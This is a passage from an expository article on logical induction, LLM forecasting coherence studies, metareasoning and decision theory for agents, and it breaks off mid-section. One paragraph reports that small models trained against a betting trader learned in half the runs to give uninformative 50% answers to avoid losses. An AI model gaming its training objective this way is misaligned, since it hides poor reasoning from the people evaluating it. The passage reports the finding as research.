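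Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 on questions from two forecasting websites and on questions generated from news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, among the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from the websites.

More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions, but it depended heavily on the consistency check. For the rule about "P and Q", the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. For negation they were 0.60 and −0.36, so models that handled negation better tended to forecast worse on the news questions. Some of the overall correlation may arise because stronger models are both more consistent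 and more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, choose a set of events and use linear programming to find the largest guaranteed profit from any combination of bets on them, using the neutral rate described above. This avoids having to choose individual checks. They gave fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a stock's past 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events made up of one, two or three of these ranges, each in a separate conversation.

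In one case, a model gave 40% to one range, 38.33% to the next and 81.67% to the two together, although the parts add up to only 78.33%. A trader who bought a third of a share in each part and sold a third of a share in the whole at those prices would gain about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

The average profit ranged from 0.2% of the stakes for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20% for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking them by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by coherence, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores. Andrews and Sarkar also note that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent without being accurate, for example by being certain that every stock will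 rise by exactly 150%.

In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of its answers were identical in all five attempts, so its incoherence wasn't mainly random. A remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning made its answers significantly less coherent, and some other irrelevant remarks increased the incoherence about tenfold. A relevant news headline also increased it. But when they asked about all 14 events in one conversation, the incoherence almost disappeared.

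The result of a test therefore also depends on which events the researchers include. The same model's answers became more exploitable when Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together. Adding events can never lower the guaranteed profit, since a trader can ignore the new ones.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that even newer models can pass simple checks and still give inconsistent probabilities. The test asks a model to infer a hidden variable from records, then estimate the probability of an event. This probability should equal the average of the event's probabilities for each value of the hidden variable, weighted by how probable each value is. Seven models passed the simpler checks almost everywhere but often broke this rule. The most coherent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about 2 and 3 percentage points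 near 50%. Within every model, larger violations went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent.

Dragonevskiy explains why even a perfectly trained model may give different answers to different wordings of a question. Suppose half the authors in the training data assert φ and half deny it. Three quarters of those who assert it write formally, and three quarters of those who deny it write informally. A model that imitates these texts perfectly will give φ a probability of 75% when the question is formal and 25% when it is informal. Each answer correctly predicts what an author with that style would write, but a trader can buy φ at 25 cents and sell it at 75, gaining 50 cents whether or not φ is true. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the data as well as possible.

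### Whether consistency makes forecasts more accurate

A correlation between coherence and accuracy doesn't show that making forecasts coherent will make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that asks a model a question together with related ones, finds the bets that would guarantee the largest profit against its answers, and adopts the prices those bets imply. When they applied it to GPT-4o mini four times with the negation check, the average violation of that check fell from 0.036 to 0.004. But the share of failures on a check about "P and Q" rose from 20% to 65%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. With two other checks, the score improved slightly, to about 0.175, but they saw no reliable gain in accuracy overall.

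The program is also expensive. Using all ten checks on one question takes 49 calls to a language model, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. Four rounds would cost an estimated $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

Replacing incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent probabilities is guaranteed to reduce their total squared error, but it can make an individual forecast worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that assigns 40% to a candidate winning by at least 1% and 50% to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more probable. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction brings the second forecast five points closer to the truth but moves the first, which was exactly right,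 five points away.

Their remedy is to examine the reasons behind each forecast. They had GPT-5.1 search the web and answer 1,587 forecasting questions, plus an average of about six related questions for each. They then trained a smaller language model to read each group of answers, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise the probabilities. The training rewarded accuracy and penalised inconsistency and large changes. The table shows changes from the original forecasts, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

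| Method | Brier score | Totals that should be 100% | Order of nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

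The full method improved both accuracy and consistency, but the forecasts were just as accurate without the penalty for inconsistency. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared, although the forecasts remained nearly as consistent. A version that read ten forecasts of the same question and no related questions still improved the Brier score by 8.9%. The full method wasn't significantly more accurate than averaging ten forecasts.

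These studies mostly don't draw on logical induction. Paleka and colleagues base their measure on Dutch book arguments and on the economist Robin Hanson's work on market scoring rules, while Andrews and Sarkar start from de Finetti's theorem. Neither paper cites logical induction. Dragonevskiy borrows its idea of testing beliefs against limited traders, but limits the traders by the number of statements in a bet instead of by computing time. For example, a bet on a negation needs only two statements, and a bet on a simple inference needs three.

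Dragonevskiy first tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The trader could guarantee itself a profit of up to 15% of its stake by betting on negations and on different formats of the same question. Training one of these models against the trader reduced the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model learned to give uninformative answers. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question can't lose to a trader that bets only on a statement and its negation. It would still fail the logical induction criterion, like the reasoner that always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents.

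Dragonevskiy added a reward for calibration, meaning that statements given a probability of 70% should be true about 70% of the time. With this reward, training reduced the inconsistencies without making the model less accurate on other tasks. But at 7 billion parameters, the model gave most of its answers a probability close to 100%, so some of its apparent coherence came from overconfidence. The training also did not make the model less likely to make up facts.

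## Choosing what to think about and inventing hypotheses

Correcting beliefs takes time and money, so a limited reasoner has to choose which beliefs to work on and when to stop. Paleka and colleagues' repeated checks, for example, cost $2,500 per question, too much for someone with a few cents at stake. Savage wanted a theory of how to make this choice when he imagined a person betting on a remote digit of pi.

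Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen desirable properties for a reasoner. One is the ability to target the claims that matter to a decision and work on them only until the right choice is clear. Their algorithm does not do this, and they see "no obvious mechanism for steering its deliberations". If a bettor needs to know one digit by tonight, the algorithm still goes through its list of traders in a fixed order and waits for whatever theorems the deductive process releases.

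A designer could steer the search for proofs from outside, because the algorithm works with any computable deductive process, including one that uses past prices to choose which proof to search for next. But the logical induction criterion doesn't depend on how good that choice is. A reasoner can be a logical inductor relative to a process that settles the bettor's digit on the first day or to one that settles it on day one million.

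### What a computation is worth

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations are worth doing. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces its theory to 1968, when Matheson and Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are likely to improve a decision. Good wanted to use this idea to control the search in chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory further in 1991, treating each computation as an action that uses resources and may lead to a better choice.

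According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the reasoner performs it and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop thinking and act. If the reasoner will decide right after a single computation c, its value is

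$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a \mid \text{result of } c)\big] - \max_a U(a) - \text{cost}(c),$$

where U(a) is the expected payoff of action a.

Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if a certain remote digit of pi is even. The reasoner's credence is 50%, so buying the ticket is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 cents. If the reasoner first computes the digit, it will buy the ticket only if the digit is even, which gives it a 50% chance of gaining 60 cents and no chance of a loss. That is worth 30 cents, minus the cost of the computation. Computing the digit is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 20 cents.

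The amount depends on the credence as well as the stakes. For the same ticket, in cents:

| Credence | Worth without thinking | Worth if the answer is free | Most that thinking can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 90% | 50 | 54 | 4 |

Thinking is most valuable when the reasoner's credence equals the price of the ticket, because the reasoner is then indifferent between buying and not buying. If the credence is 90%, the answer would probably not change the decision.

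Most thinking takes several steps. In Hay and colleagues' version of the problem, the reasoner can either run another computation, at a cost, or stop and take the option that looks best so far. They prove that the best plan uses, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost per computation. If each computation costs 1 cent, the best plan for the bettor with a credence of 50% uses at most 20 on average.

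In an adaptation of one of their examples, a reasoner can win a dollar by choosing one of two options. Option A wins with probability 1/2. Option B wins with probability 1/3 or 2/3, with equal likelihood, and the reasoner can simulate it for 0.6 cents a time. Each simulated win doubles the odds that B's probability is 2/3, and each loss halves them. At this cost, the best plan is to keep simulating until the wins and losses differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but a particular run can take much longer.

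About once in 290 attempts, the reasoner will have seen seven wins and seven losses after 14 simulations. By then it has spent 8.4 cents on simulations, although learning B's true probability was never worth more than 8.3 cents. But its beliefs are the same as they were at the start, so if thinking was worthwhile then, it still is. An optimal reasoner can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. It is certain to stop eventually, but there is no limit on how long that might take.

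A simpler method is to assume that each computation will be the last. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy. It never computes when the best plan would be to stop, but it often stops too early. For example, suppose that computing the digit takes two steps of 5 cents each, and the result of the first step reveals nothing by itself. The whole computation costs 10 cents and is worth 20. The myopic policy never starts, because the first step alone costs 5 cents and has no benefit.

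The best question to think about also depends on the alternatives. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, option A is equally likely to be worth −$1.50 or $1.50, option B is equally likely to be worth $0.25 or $1.75, and finding out the value of either one costs $0.20. If the only other option is to do nothing, the reasoner should investigate A first. If there is a third option worth exactly $1, it should investigate B first. No ranking that scores each question on its own can get both cases right.

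### What a logical inductor could contribute

The ticket calculation starts from a credence of 50%, and a logical inductor can supply such credences. It can also supply beliefs about its own future prices, which matter because a computation is useful only if it might change the reasoner's mind. *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, an early paper on metareasoning, defines the expected value of computation in terms of the probabilities that the reasoner is likely to hold after the computation.

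Suppose a logical inductor prices "this digit is even" at 50 cents and assigns equal probability to a price of 90 or 10 cents next week. A bettor who relies on these prices can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the digit is even. Buying now has an expected profit of 10 cents. If the ticket will still be on sale next week at 40 cents, waiting gives the bettor a 50% chance of a bet worth 50 cents, for an expected profit of 25 cents, which is 15 cents more. If next week's price will instead be either 55 or 45 cents, waiting adds nothing, because the bettor would buy the ticket in both cases. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's current prices come to agree with its expectations of its future prices, so these forecasts are at least consistent with its present beliefs.

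A forecast of next week's price covers everything the algorithm will do in the meantime, but to choose between two calculations, the bettor needs to know what each would achieve. A logical inductor can help with this because claims such as "this program will finish within a million steps" are statements of arithmetic. The inductor learns patterns in running times and outputs as it learns other patterns.

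However, it doesn't supply the cost of a step, which depends on the reasoner's circumstances and not on any theorem. It has no rule for stopping, since it publishes new prices every day forever. It also can't direct its computation to the better of the two calculations. Consulting it takes computation too, which would cost far more than 20 cents if it meant running the algorithm in "Logical Induction" for even a few days.

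Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could choose what to compute and use a partly trained logical inductor to identify which facts are likely to be related to a question. The program might occasionally train the inductor further if it calculated that this was the best use of its resources. They call these ideas purely speculative.

Metareasoning has had practical uses elsewhere. Russell and Wefald applied it to Othello, and Hay and colleagues to Go. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses it as a guide for AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface. Some of these agents' tools both return information and change the outside world, so thinking is harder to separate from acting.

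### Deciding how to decide

Working out the value of a computation is also a computation. Suppose the bettor thinks computing the digit is equally likely to cost 10 cents or 50, and can't stop once they start. The expected cost is 30 cents, more than the 20 cents the answer is worth, so the bettor should buy the ticket without computing the digit. If they could find out the cost first, they would compute the digit only when it costs 10 cents. That would raise their expected profit from 10 cents to 15, so finding out the cost is worth up to 5 cents. But the bettor may not know how hard it is to find out the cost either, and so on.

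Planning can easily take more work than the thinking it is meant to control. Hay and colleagues consider a reasoner that must choose between an option with a known chance of success and one with an unknown chance, which it can simulate before choosing. If each simulation costs a ten-thousandth of the prize, the best plan never uses more than 2,497 simulations, but a plan of that length has to cover about three million combinations of successes and failures.

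*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and that optimising this search would require another level of reasoning above it. In practice, researchers often use the myopic policy. Horvitz and Breese, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, ask instead how a reasoner should divide its limited resources between planning a solution and carrying it out.

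The economist Barton Lipman addresses the regress directly in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). He imagines someone who can take $100 or an unknown prize, which is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. This person knows the rule but not the prize. They could try to calculate it or buy a book of algorithms, but they may not know whether their calculator can handle the number or whether the book would help. Each way of reducing their uncertainty adds an option that brings its own uncertainty.

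Lipman asks whether this process ever ends, in the sense that every way of resolving the person's uncertainty is already among their options. An infinite series of levels isn't always enough. Someone could plan to perform one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end. That plan belongs to none of the levels, so it has to be added after all of them, and it may bring new uncertainty. Lipman proves that if the process continues far enough beyond the first infinite series, it always stops adding anything new. The proof assumes only that a single computation can't draw on too many sources of uncertainty.

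At that point, the model contains all the person's options and how each one looks to them. Lipman argues that the person will then choose what looks best, since nothing else could explain their choice. So it isn't contradictory to describe someone as a limited reasoner who picks the best available way of deciding. The person doesn't have to think through the infinite series, which is only the theorist's way of constructing the model.

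The result doesn't show how to construct the final set of options. It also takes people's perceptions as given, however mistaken, and Lipman considers it an important and difficult question where these perceptions come from. Logical induction addresses part of that question. Lipman represents ignorance of logic by letting people consider logically impossible states, which they rule out by thinking, much as proofs rule out plausible worlds. Logical induction adds a standard for the probabilities a reasoner should hold before it rules those worlds out.

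Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, turn the many levels of decision into a single choice. In their theory, a person chooses a program, and the person's utility depends both on what the program outputs and on what it costs to run. A program might compute for a while and then give up, so the choice of a program already includes the choice of when to stop. The expected utility of a program M is

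$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\; u\big(s,\ \text{output of } M \text{ in } s,\ \text{cost of } M \text{ in } s\big),$$

where s ranges over the states the person considers possible. These may include impossible ones, such as a state in which a composite number is prime or a slow program is fast.

In one of their examples, a person wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and receives $1 for passing. They expect many people without a computer to pass unless the number is easy. But the best choice depends heavily on the person's credence that the number is prime. Only about 1 in 230 hundred-digit numbers is prime, so for one picked at random, answering "not prime" without any calculation would win about $991 on average. Passing makes sense only if the chances are almost exactly even, for example because someone chose the number to make the question hard.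 The theory doesn't determine which credence is reasonable, which is the question logical induction addresses.

Halpern and Pass also show that information can be valuable even if it changes no relevant probability. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth a million dollars, and its combination is a string of 40 zeros and ones. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, but at one attempt per second, they reduce the time needed to try every combination from about 35,000 years to 12 days. Similarly, a lemma can make a proof easier to find without making the theorem more likely to be true. So a result might be worth having even if a logical inductor could correctly predict that it will not move the theorem's price.

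The theory's assumptions bring back the regress. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which develops the same approach for games, Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they assume people understand how much computation each program takes. They add that calculating the probabilities may also take a lot of computation, and that it's unclear what the best decision would be for someone who hasn't calculated them.

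### Separate standards for beliefs and inquiries

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the regress arises from trying to solve all the levels at once. His *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) objects that Lipman's infinite constructions look less and less like problems that limited people face. Each further level is much harder to solve and soon adds very little. Another common reply is satisficing, or accepting the first option that is good enough. Thorstad doesn't see how it helps, because a person still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at the options.

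Thorstad proposes judging actions, ways of deliberating, and ways of choosing how to deliberate separately, each by whether it is the best option available at its own level. People face only the first few levels, because they have no real options at the higher ones. Even if someone could deliberate at the twelfth level, doing nothing there would probably be best. People also don't need to calculate at every level, since a feeling that an answer might be wrong can be enough to make them check it.

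On this view, a person can manage their thinking well and still end up with an irrational belief. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Thorstad thinks their belief is irrational, but that it may have been reasonable for them not to check a quick method that usually works. On the older view, which Thorstad traces to Herbert Simon, the belief would be rational if it came from an appropriate way of thinking.

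In *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Thorstad applies the same separation to norms of inquiry, the standards for how to investigate a question. One such norm is that we have a reason against an inquiry if it uses up something valuable. In one example, a security manager has 17 hours of video of a suspected shoplifter. The first hour is convincing, but she watches the other 16 anyway. Her belief that the suspect is a thief is rational even though her inquiry is wasteful.

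A logical inductor can be just as wasteful, spending all its time on statements that nobody cares about, and still meet the criterion, which applies only to its prices. If Thorstad is right, this isn't a fault in a theory of belief, but a limited reasoner also needs a theory of inquiry. However, belief and inquiry are less separate for logical questions than they are in Gertrude's case. Thorstad points out that many theories of belief, including any that require logical omniscience, would have required suitably educated people to believe Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. To avoid this, a theory has to let rational belief depend on how much thinking someone has done. Logical induction does this by assigning prices day by day, but it doesn't specify what the reasoner should think about each day.

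Thorstad's separation explains why there can be a best way to deliberate without an answer to every higher question, but a bettor who doesn't know what resources the computation will require still has to find that way.

### Old evidence

Scientists also have to decide whether to keep testing the theories they have or look for new ones. The standard example is Mercury's orbit, which slowly rotates by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Urbain Le Verrier identified the anomaly in 1859, and Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. (Garrabrant and colleagues write that astronomers had known about it for hundreds of years, but the gap was 56 years.)

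Eells's problem of old evidence is how a fact already known can support a new theory. It has two parts: learning that the theory implies the fact, and inventing the theory.

A reasoner without logical omniscience can deal with the implication. For example, suppose a physicist gives a new theory a probability of 10% before anyone has worked out what it predicts for Mercury. If the theory is right, there is a 90% chance that the calculation will produce the known anomaly, allowing for mistakes and approximations. If it is wrong, the chance is 10%. When the calculation does produce the anomaly, the probability of the theory rises to

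$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

The orbit was already certain, so the increase came entirely from the result of the calculation. That result is a mathematical fact, so a logical inductor can be uncertain about it. Garrabrant and colleagues say their framework could also cover observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image, alongside mathematical statements, but they leave this to later work.

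*Logical Induction* claims only that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence in a weak sense, because they get better over time at recognising patterns in data they have already seen. It is not obvious how the paper's algorithm does this, because it gives a trader no credit for explaining the past. Suppose trader 1,000 uses a rule that fits everything the deductive process released in the first 999 days. The trader still starts on day 1,000 with a total weight of $2^{-1000}$, the same as if its rule had fitted nothing, and it can earn money only from later bets.

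A trader can still use old evidence within its own program. For example, it could test a growing number of rules against the statements already settled, then bet on the rule with the best record. A rule that fits the old data would influence the trader's bets as soon as the trader tested it. This is closer to what happened with general relativity, but the trader still needs a supply of rules to test.

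### Why a list of traders does not explain discovery

A perfect Bayesian never invents a hypothesis, because it has tracked every possible one from the start. A logical inductor is a little closer to a human scientist, because it considers more traders each day. But Garrabrant and colleagues concede that it "invents" theories "by sheer brute force", going through every polynomial-time method for detecting patterns.

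Listing the methods takes no insight. A useful one must be somewhere on the list, but it could be very far down. If programs are listed in order of length, one a day, a 100-bit program could come after about $10^{30}$ others, which would take more than $10^{27}$ years to list.

More importantly, nothing the reasoner learns changes the order in which the algorithm adds traders. It adds trader 1,000 on day 1,000 whether the existing traders are predicting well or badly. Physicists, by contrast, learned from Mercury's orbit where Newton's theory failed and what a better theory would have to predict. An anomaly like this rules out most candidates before anyone has to try them. A trader can search more intelligently within its own program, but then the explanation of discovery lies in that program, which the theory doesn't describe.

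A reasoner can treat the search for a hypothesis as a computation and weigh its expected benefit against the resources it uses. Suppose a better rule would earn the reasoner $20 in future bets, and a search program has a 10% chance of finding one in the next hour. The hour is then worth up to $2. A logical inductor could supply the 10% without knowing what the rule would be, because whether the program will output a rule that fits the known data is a question about a computation. Halpern and Pass likewise let the difficulty of finding a program count against it, since some algorithms are more obvious than others. These calculations help a reasoner decide whether to run a given search, but someone first has to design a search that is better than trying everything.

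Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a more practical version of their method, limited to one subject and a selected collection of fast traders. They say experiments are needed to find out whether it would learn logical patterns well. Such a system could avoid most of the useless programs on the full list, but the people who selected its traders would have done much of the work of inventing hypotheses.

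## Acting on the beliefs of a logical inductor

The bettor considering a ticket on a digit of pi only had to compare the logical inductor's price for "this digit is even" with the cost of the ticket, because buying the ticket doesn't change the digit. In most decisions, though, the outcome depends on what the agent does, so the agent needs a separate estimate for each action. The obvious design is an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate its payoff for each action, assuming it takes that action, and then takes the one with the highest estimate.

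### Building the agent

To estimate a payoff X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues add up the prices of statements about its size. On day n, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{P}_n(X > 0) + \mathbb{P}_n(X > \tfrac{1}{n}) + \dots + \mathbb{P}_n(X > \tfrac{n-1}{n})\Big).$$

If the reasoner is certain on day 10 that X is 0.5, the five statements from "X > 0" to "X > 0.4" cost a dollar each and the five from "X > 0.5" to "X > 0.9" cost nothing, so the estimate is 5/10. An agent whose payoffs are in dollars only has to rescale them to fit between 0 and 1.

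To estimate the payoff of a particular action, the agent replaces each of these prices with a conditional price,

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi \mid \psi) = \frac{\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi \text{ and } \psi)}{\mathbb{P}_n(\psi)},$$

where ψ is the statement that the agent takes that action today. The agent is itself a program, so ψ is a statement about a program's output, and the inductor can price it as it would price a statement about a digit of pi. The inductor publishes the day's prices first, and the agent then works out which estimate is higher and acts.

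This agent follows evidential decision theory, so it judges an action by the outcome it expects conditional on taking that action. Under causal decision theory, the main alternative, an agent judges an action by what the action causes.

### Five dollars or ten

Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10 every day, and its payoff is the amount it takes. It should take the $10. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that for some logical inductors, the agent takes the $5 every time.

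The problem comes from bets that apply only if the agent takes a certain action. Suppose "the agent takes the $10" costs 20 cents and "the agent takes the $10 and receives $10" costs 2 cents. The conditional price of receiving $10 is then 2/20, or 10%. A trader who thinks even this is too high can sell one share of the second statement for 2 cents and spend the money on a tenth of a share of the first. If the agent takes the $5, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the $10 and receives it, the trader owes a dollar, collects 10 cents and loses 90 cents.

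At a conditional price of 10%, the agent expects only $1 from taking the $10, assuming it would otherwise receive nothing. It expects $5 from taking the $5, so it takes the $5. The trader's bets are then void, so it loses no money and can make them again the next day. In Garrabrant's example, one trader in a logical inductor starts with most of the wealth and keeps the estimate for the $10 close to zero in this way. Other traders may know that the estimate is too low, but they can't profit from buying the same contracts, because their bets are void too.

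The estimate for the $5 is accurate, and the estimate for the $10 is wrong but never costs anyone money. The inductor meets the logical induction criterion throughout.

### Why the theorems allow this

A logical inductor is supposed to learn relations between statements. Here, "the agent takes the $10" and "the agent takes the $10 and receives $10" are always either both true or both false, so their prices should come together. They do, but the ratio between them can still be wrong. In this invented example, the first price on day n is $1/n^2$ dollars:

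| Day | "Takes the $10" | "Takes the $10 and receives $10" | Conditional price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 cent | 0.1 cents | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01 cents | 0.001 cents | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 cents | 0.00001 cents | 10% |

The difference between the two prices tends to zero, which is all the theorem requires. A trader could sell one share of the first statement and buy one of the second every day, but from day 10 on, its gains would total only about 9.5 cents. It could try to gain more by trading more shares, but if the deductive process reveals the agent's action and payoff only on the following day, each trade is risky until then, so a limited budget restricts how many shares it can trade.

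If the price of "takes the $10" never fell below 1 cent, the error couldn't last. With a conditional price of 10%, the gap would be at least 0.9 cents every day, and the trader's gains would be unlimited. So the guarantees for conditional estimates depend on the condition's probability staying above some positive minimum. An agent that always rejects an action loses these guarantees for its estimate of what that action would yield.

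In a comment on Garrabrant's essay, Sam Eisenstat points out that this example has a simpler solution, which is to require the inductor to price every statement already proved at a dollar and to make its prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly. If the agent can prove that taking the $10 pays $10, the conditional price is then exactly 100%, however unlikely the action is. But Eisenstat adds that the example is only an illustration. The decisions of interest are those in which the agent can't prove what an action would bring and has to generalise from experience, and he thinks these require new ideas.

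Another commenter, William_S, suggested giving money to traders who bet that every action has some minimum probability. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't bankrupt the trader behind the false estimate. That trader's contracts are void unless the agent takes the action, so the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes it, whatever probability the market assigns to the action.

### Fermat's last theorem and impossible actions

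The agent in this example is deterministic, so if its program outputs "take the $5", then "the agent takes the $10" is false as a matter of arithmetic. To compare its options, the agent has to consider what would happen if that statement were true. Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate counterpossibles with Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any n above 2. If asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, a mathematician would have said that some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. The theorem was proved in 1994, so we now know that assuming it is false leads to a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies everything, one can now also answer that 1 would equal 2. The first answer seems much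 more sensible, and mathematicians rely on that kind of reasoning whenever they refute a conjecture by working out its consequences.

A logical inductor could plausibly give the sensible answer before the proof arrives. It might price "Fermat's last theorem is false" at 5 cents and "the theorem is false and a non-modular elliptic curve exists" at 4.9 cents, for a conditional price of 98%. Once the deductive process releases the proof, both prices approach zero. The conditional price could then be 90%, if they fall to 0.001 and 0.0009 cents, or 10%, if they fall to 0.001 and 0.0001 cents, and the criterion permits either, as it did for the $10.

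Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a statement gives another logical inductor, for the original axioms together with that statement. But this is useful only if the statement is consistent with the axioms, and a counterpossible starts from a statement that is inconsistent with them. They think an inductor's answers are probably reasonable if the proof of inconsistency takes a long time to find, but they have no guarantee of this, even for the period before the proof.

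Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that counterpossibles are central to designing robust decision-making algorithms. An agent that weighs three actions has to model what would happen if its own program produced each of three outputs, although the program can produce only one. Before the agent decides, the inductor can be as uncertain about the output as mathematicians were about Fermat's theorem in 1993. But after the agent has taken the $5 a thousand times, the inductor is nearly certain that it will do so again. Its estimate of what would happen if the agent took the $10 is then no more reliable than an answer, given after 1994, about what would follow if Fermat's theorem were false.

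### Random exploration

A common remedy in machine learning is to have the agent occasionally try actions it doesn't think are best. Garrabrant considers an agent that takes an action whenever the price of "the agent takes this action" falls below some small number ε, and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best.

This rule makes the exploration look random, even though the agent is deterministic. Suppose ε is 1% and the agent currently prefers the $5. If a share of "takes the $10" costs less than 1 cent, the agent takes the $10 and the share pays a dollar. Otherwise, the agent takes the $5 and the share is worthless. Traders profit from any predictable pattern in these outcomes, so the price settles very close to 1 cent. The agent therefore takes the $10 about one day in a hundred, on days that no fast program can predict.

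Traders can now lose money on bets about the $10. A trader that sells one contract a day at a conditional price of 10% loses 90 cents each time the agent explores. If it starts with $90, it runs out of money after 100 explorations, or about 10,000 days. The estimate for the $10 then rises, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but about 1% of days.

Taking the $5 once in a hundred days costs the agent only 5 cents a day on average, but exploration can also mean taking a disastrous action. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and tries a given bad action once in a million decisions will take it about once every 1,000 days. Lowering ε further makes such accidents rarer but also slows learning. At one exploration in a million decisions, the trader with $90 could maintain its false estimate for 100 million decisions.

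The agent could also explore less often over time, for example with a probability of 1/n on day n. The share of days spent exploring then approaches zero, but the number of explorations still grows without limit, so a trader can make unlimited gains by correcting a false estimate. The agent would explore about 14 times in the first million days and about 7 more times by day one billion. This reduces the average loss from exploration to almost nothing, but it doesn't protect the agent from an action that is fatal the first time.

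### When others predict the agent

Garrabrant considers it a larger problem that the agent can now take an action either because that action has the highest estimate or because the exploration rule requires it. If someone is trying to predict the agent, the same action can have different consequences depending on the reason for it.

In one of his examples, the agent again takes $5 or $10, but it also receives a bonus of $100 times the day's price of "the agent takes the $5". At a price of 99%, the bonus is $99. This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people whom it expects to turn down a smaller sum. Here the logical inductor that the agent consults is also the predictor.

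| The agent usually takes | Price of "takes the $5" | Payoff for taking $5 | Payoff for taking $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 99% | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | 1% | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually takes the $5 receives $104 on most days. When it explores by taking the $10, it receives $109, because the exploration is unexpected and the price of "takes the $5" is still high. It therefore learns that taking the $10 pays $5 more and starts to take it regularly. The price then falls, and the agent ends up with about $11 a day. Exploring doesn't lead it back to the $5, because taking the $5 unexpectedly now pays only $6.

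A causal decision theorist would say the agent is right to take the $10, because the price is already fixed when it acts. But Garrabrant's agent is meant to follow evidential decision theory, which normally recommends the $5 here because taking it is evidence of a high price. The agent learns to take the $10 instead because its only evidence about taking the $5 comes from exploration, when the action and the prediction are unrelated.

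The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets $3 and the other gets nothing. The agent plays against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. If both start by cooperating, the agent's unpredictable defections earn $3 instead of $2, so it learns to defect more often. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up with $1. The agent never connects this loss with its own behaviour, because the opponent's prediction on any given day doesn't depend on whether the agent defects that day.

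### Choosing a policy after computing the answer

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee every exploration. Suppose the agent learns the result of a fair coin toss, which the predictor doesn't know, and then takes $5 or $10. If the coin landed heads, the agent also receives up to $100, depending on how strongly the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 after tails. With a perfect predictor, the four possible policies pay:

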